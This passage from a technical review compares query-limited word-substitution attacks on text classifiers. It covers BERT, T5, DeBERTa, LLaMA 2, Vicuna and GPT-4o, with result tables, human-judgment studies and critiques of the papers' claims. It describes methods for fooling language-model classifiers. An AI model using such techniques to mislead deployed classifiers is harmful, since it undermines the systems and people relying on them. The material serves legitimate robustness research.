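LBA, which Guo and colleagues published in July 2026, is designed for budgets of 50 to 1,000 queries. It randomly picks a position that has already been changed and a synonym to put there, then uses the product of two scores to decide whether the resulting text is promising enough to query.

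The first is a quality score that combines four measures: the reduction in changed words (weight 0.50), semantic similarity (0.25), grammar (0.15), and perplexity (0.10). Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is under a language model. Higher perplexity raises the score in the printed formula, which is presumably a sign error because the attack is meant to produce fluent text.

The second score depends on how often changes at a position have produced adversarial texts so far. Both methods favour positions where changes have already worked, but LBA raises a position's score after a success and favours high scores, while TextHacker lowers the score and favours low ones. In LBA, a position with three more successes than another scores e³ (about 20) times as high. TextHacker avoids such large gaps by using a function that levels off.

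LBA takes its accept-or-reject rule from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. Guo and colleagues write that the rule provides a convergence guarantee, but the standard proof assumes a fixed distribution and a correction that matches how the method proposes new samples. LBA's distribution changes as the attack learns, and its correction depends on similarity even though it draws positions and synonyms at random, ignoring similarity. The standard proof therefore doesn't cover LBA, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

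In an ablation on short film reviews, LBA changed 14.0% of the words when it used both scores, 16.6% with only the quality score and 19.6% with only the position score. Learning from labels raised the share of queried texts that were adversarial from 21.8% to 28.8%. The quality score, which needs no labels, did more than the position score to reduce the share of words changed.

### The order depends on the budget

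The next table gives the average semantic similarity, in percent, of adversarial texts aimed at BERT with a limit of 1,000 queries. The figures come from the HQA-Attack paper.

| Dataset | Genetic search | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 62.5 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 74.2 |
| AG | 60.5 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| Yahoo | 68.7 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Yelp | 71.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
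| IMDB | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 89.2 |

HQA-Attack leads on every dataset, and the genetic search trails TextHoaxer. In the LeapAttack paper, Ye and colleagues instead let each attack run until it stopped improving. Their similarities follow, with the number of queries in brackets:

| Dataset | Genetic search | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 64.8 (1,905) | 67.3 (800) | 68.0 (750) |
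| AG | 68.9 (7,137) | 63.8 (1,400) | 69.9 (2,572) |
| Yahoo | 71.6 (6,263) | 70.9 (1,500) | 72.0 (1,812) |
| Yelp | 78.4 (10,431) | 74.6 (1,381) | 80.5 (2,908) |
| IMDB | 87.5 (10,004) | 85.3 (1,416) | 89.3 (2,795) |

With enough queries, the genetic search overtakes TextHoaxer on four of the five datasets. Ye and colleagues explain in the TextHoaxer paper that a genetic search has to repeat the same operations for every text in its group, while TextHoaxer works on only one. TextHoaxer therefore makes faster progress at first. But the genetic search tries every synonym of a word and combines the results, so it can still find improvements after TextHoaxer has stalled. On MR, where reviews average only 20 words, the genetic search never catches up, perhaps because there are fewer combinations to try.

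LeapAttack's position is less certain because its results differ between its own paper and the HQA-Attack rerun. On AG News, it scored 68.8% after 1,400 queries in its own paper and 62.6% after 1,000 in the rerun. The 400 extra queries are unlikely to explain the difference.

LBA's experiments cover smaller budgets. The following results are again for BERT, with similarity in percent and the share of changed words in brackets:

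| Attack | AG, 100 queries | AG, 300 queries | Yelp, 200 queries | Yelp, 600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 66.9 (39%) | 74.7 (29%) | 69.2 (34%) | 80.2 (20%) |
| TextHoaxer | 78.8 (25%) | 84.2 (18%) | 85.8 (17%) | 91.0 (11%) |
| LeapAttack | 72.9 (32%) | 86.2 (16%) | 79.9 (23%) | 90.2 (13%) |
| HQA-Attack | 71.8 (34%) | 86.5 (15%) | 79.4 (24%) | 90.0 (13%) |
| LBA | 85.0 (14%) | 86.5 (13%) | 92.6 (8%) | 94.2 (7%) |

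LBA has a large lead at the smallest query budgets. On AG News, HQA-Attack matches its similarity by 300 queries but still changes slightly more words. LBA keeps a clear lead on the longer Yelp reviews, where restoring words one by one takes many queries.

In this table, HQA-Attack is well behind TextHoaxer on AG News with 100 queries, although in its own paper it is ahead at every budget from 100 to 1,000. TextHoaxer's similarity score also differs between the papers, at 78.8% after 100 queries here but only 63.2% after 1,000 in the HQA-Attack paper. Both papers name the same sentence encoder, so the gap may come from differences in the copy of BERT attacked, the choice of texts or the way the score was computed. Scores from different papers are therefore unsafe to compare.

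### What fixes the success rate

The attacks in most of these comparisons share a random start, as in the TextHoaxer experiments, so they succeed equally often and the results compare only the quality of their adversarial texts. In the LBA paper, the shared success rate on AG News rose from 78% with 100 queries to 88% with 300, because a larger budget allows more queries for the random start.

In the TextHacker paper, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words, so an attack that removes more unnecessary changes succeeds more often. With 2,000 queries on AG News, TextHacker succeeded on 63.2% of texts, the genetic search on 54.7% and TextHoaxer on 52.0%.

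These rates are also low because the experiment allowed only four synonyms per word. With up to 50 synonyms and the same 25% limit, the genetic search succeeded on about 94% of AG News texts in its original paper, which does not report the number of queries. The choice of permitted words probably affects the success rate more than the search method does. It also affects whether the resulting texts still make sense.

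### Similarity scores and human readers

A synonym set usually ignores context, so a replacement may be close to a different sense of the original word than the one in the text. The TextHacker paper gives an example in which both the genetic search and TextHoaxer replaced "heroine" in a film review with "smack", a slang word for the drug heroin. In another, TextHoaxer changed "security firm" to "insurance resolute".

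Average scores can hide such errors, especially in long texts. In a 48-word restaurant review, LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks", a mistake a reader would notice immediately, and replaced one other word. Only about 4% of the words changed, and Guo and colleagues present the result as an example of superior fluency.

TextHoaxer, the genetic search and HQA-Attack all optimise the similarity scores later used to compare them. TextHacker does not use these scores. On long film reviews, it changed fewer words than TextHoaxer (3.4% against 5.1%) but had a lower similarity score (82.3% against 85.8%). However, 20 volunteers who judged altered short reviews rated TextHacker's as closer to the originals than those of TextHoaxer or the genetic search.

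Readers can also check whether an altered text keeps its original label. The next table gives the percentage of labels from readers that matched the original label:

| Study and dataset | Genetic search | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | TextHacker | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues, IMDB | 96 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues, MR | 79.0 | 81.5 | – | – | 84.5 | – |
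| HQA-Attack paper, MR | 82.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 87.4 | – | – |
| HQA-Attack paper, IMDB | 84.4 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 88.6 | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues, MR | 62.8 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 65.2 | – | 70.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, IMDB | 64.4 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 88.3 | – | 90.6 |

Each paper's own attack performed best, but by small margins. The HQA-Attack and LBA studies used 50 texts per attack and dataset, so a single text accounts for two percentage points. Results for the genetic search on IMDB range from 64.4% to 96%, perhaps partly because Guo and colleagues allowed only 700 queries, too few for a full round in the worst case.

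The low figures on MR in the LBA study, where the attacks had 100 queries, are more worrying. MR has two labels, so a reader who guesses is right half the time. If readers guessed whenever a review had become unclear, LBA's 70.4% would mean that only about 41% of the altered reviews still had a clear sentiment. None of these studies reports how well readers did on the unaltered reviews, so the attacks may not have caused all of the errors.

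Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as a judge, and this test does include a baseline. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly but only 66.2% of LBA's altered versions. On the longer Yelp reviews, its accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 94.7%. A language model can itself be fooled, but the readers' results also showed the most damage to short reviews. GPT-4o rated only 38% of LBA's altered MR reviews and 16% of its AG News texts as fully understood.

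Some researchers argue that these measures of quality matter little for security because real attackers do not need imperceptible changes. Liu and colleagues accept that this may be reasonable, but say quality still matters when researchers use the texts to evaluate models or train more robust ones. Counting texts whose meaning has changed as successful attacks makes a classifier look less robust than it is, and training on them teaches it wrong labels.

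### Newer language models as classifiers

Most of these experiments attacked BERT or older classifiers. Liu and colleagues also attacked T5 and DeBERTa, two later language models, with 1,000 queries. HQA-Attack again had the highest similarity on all five datasets, but it often changed more words than it did for BERT. On long film reviews, it changed 3.6% of the words for BERT, 6.1% for T5 and 10.0% for DeBERTa.

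Guo and colleagues tested three larger models, the seven-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna and a small version of GPT-4o. The name they give for the GPT-4o version belongs to a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model they attacked. The next table compares these models with BERT at the smallest budgets, 50 queries for MR and 200 for Yelp. The success rates for the three larger models are approximate.

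| Classifier | MR: success | MR: words changed by LBA | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2 | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

LBA still had the highest similarity and the fewest changed words of the four attacks in this test, so its advantage at small budgets is not specific to BERT. GPT-4o was clearly harder to attack. All three larger models are now old, so their results cannot replace tests on the leading models of late 2026.

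The Yelp results also show the difference between attacking a model directly and reusing texts made for another model. GPT-4o, used as a judge, correctly labelled 94.7% of the reviews that had fooled BERT. When the attacks queried a GPT-4o model directly, they changed its label on about half of the reviews. Some of the new labels may have been correct, because LBA replaced more than a fifth of the words, which could have changed a review's meaning. The readers in the LBA study did not check for this, since they saw only texts aimed at BERT.
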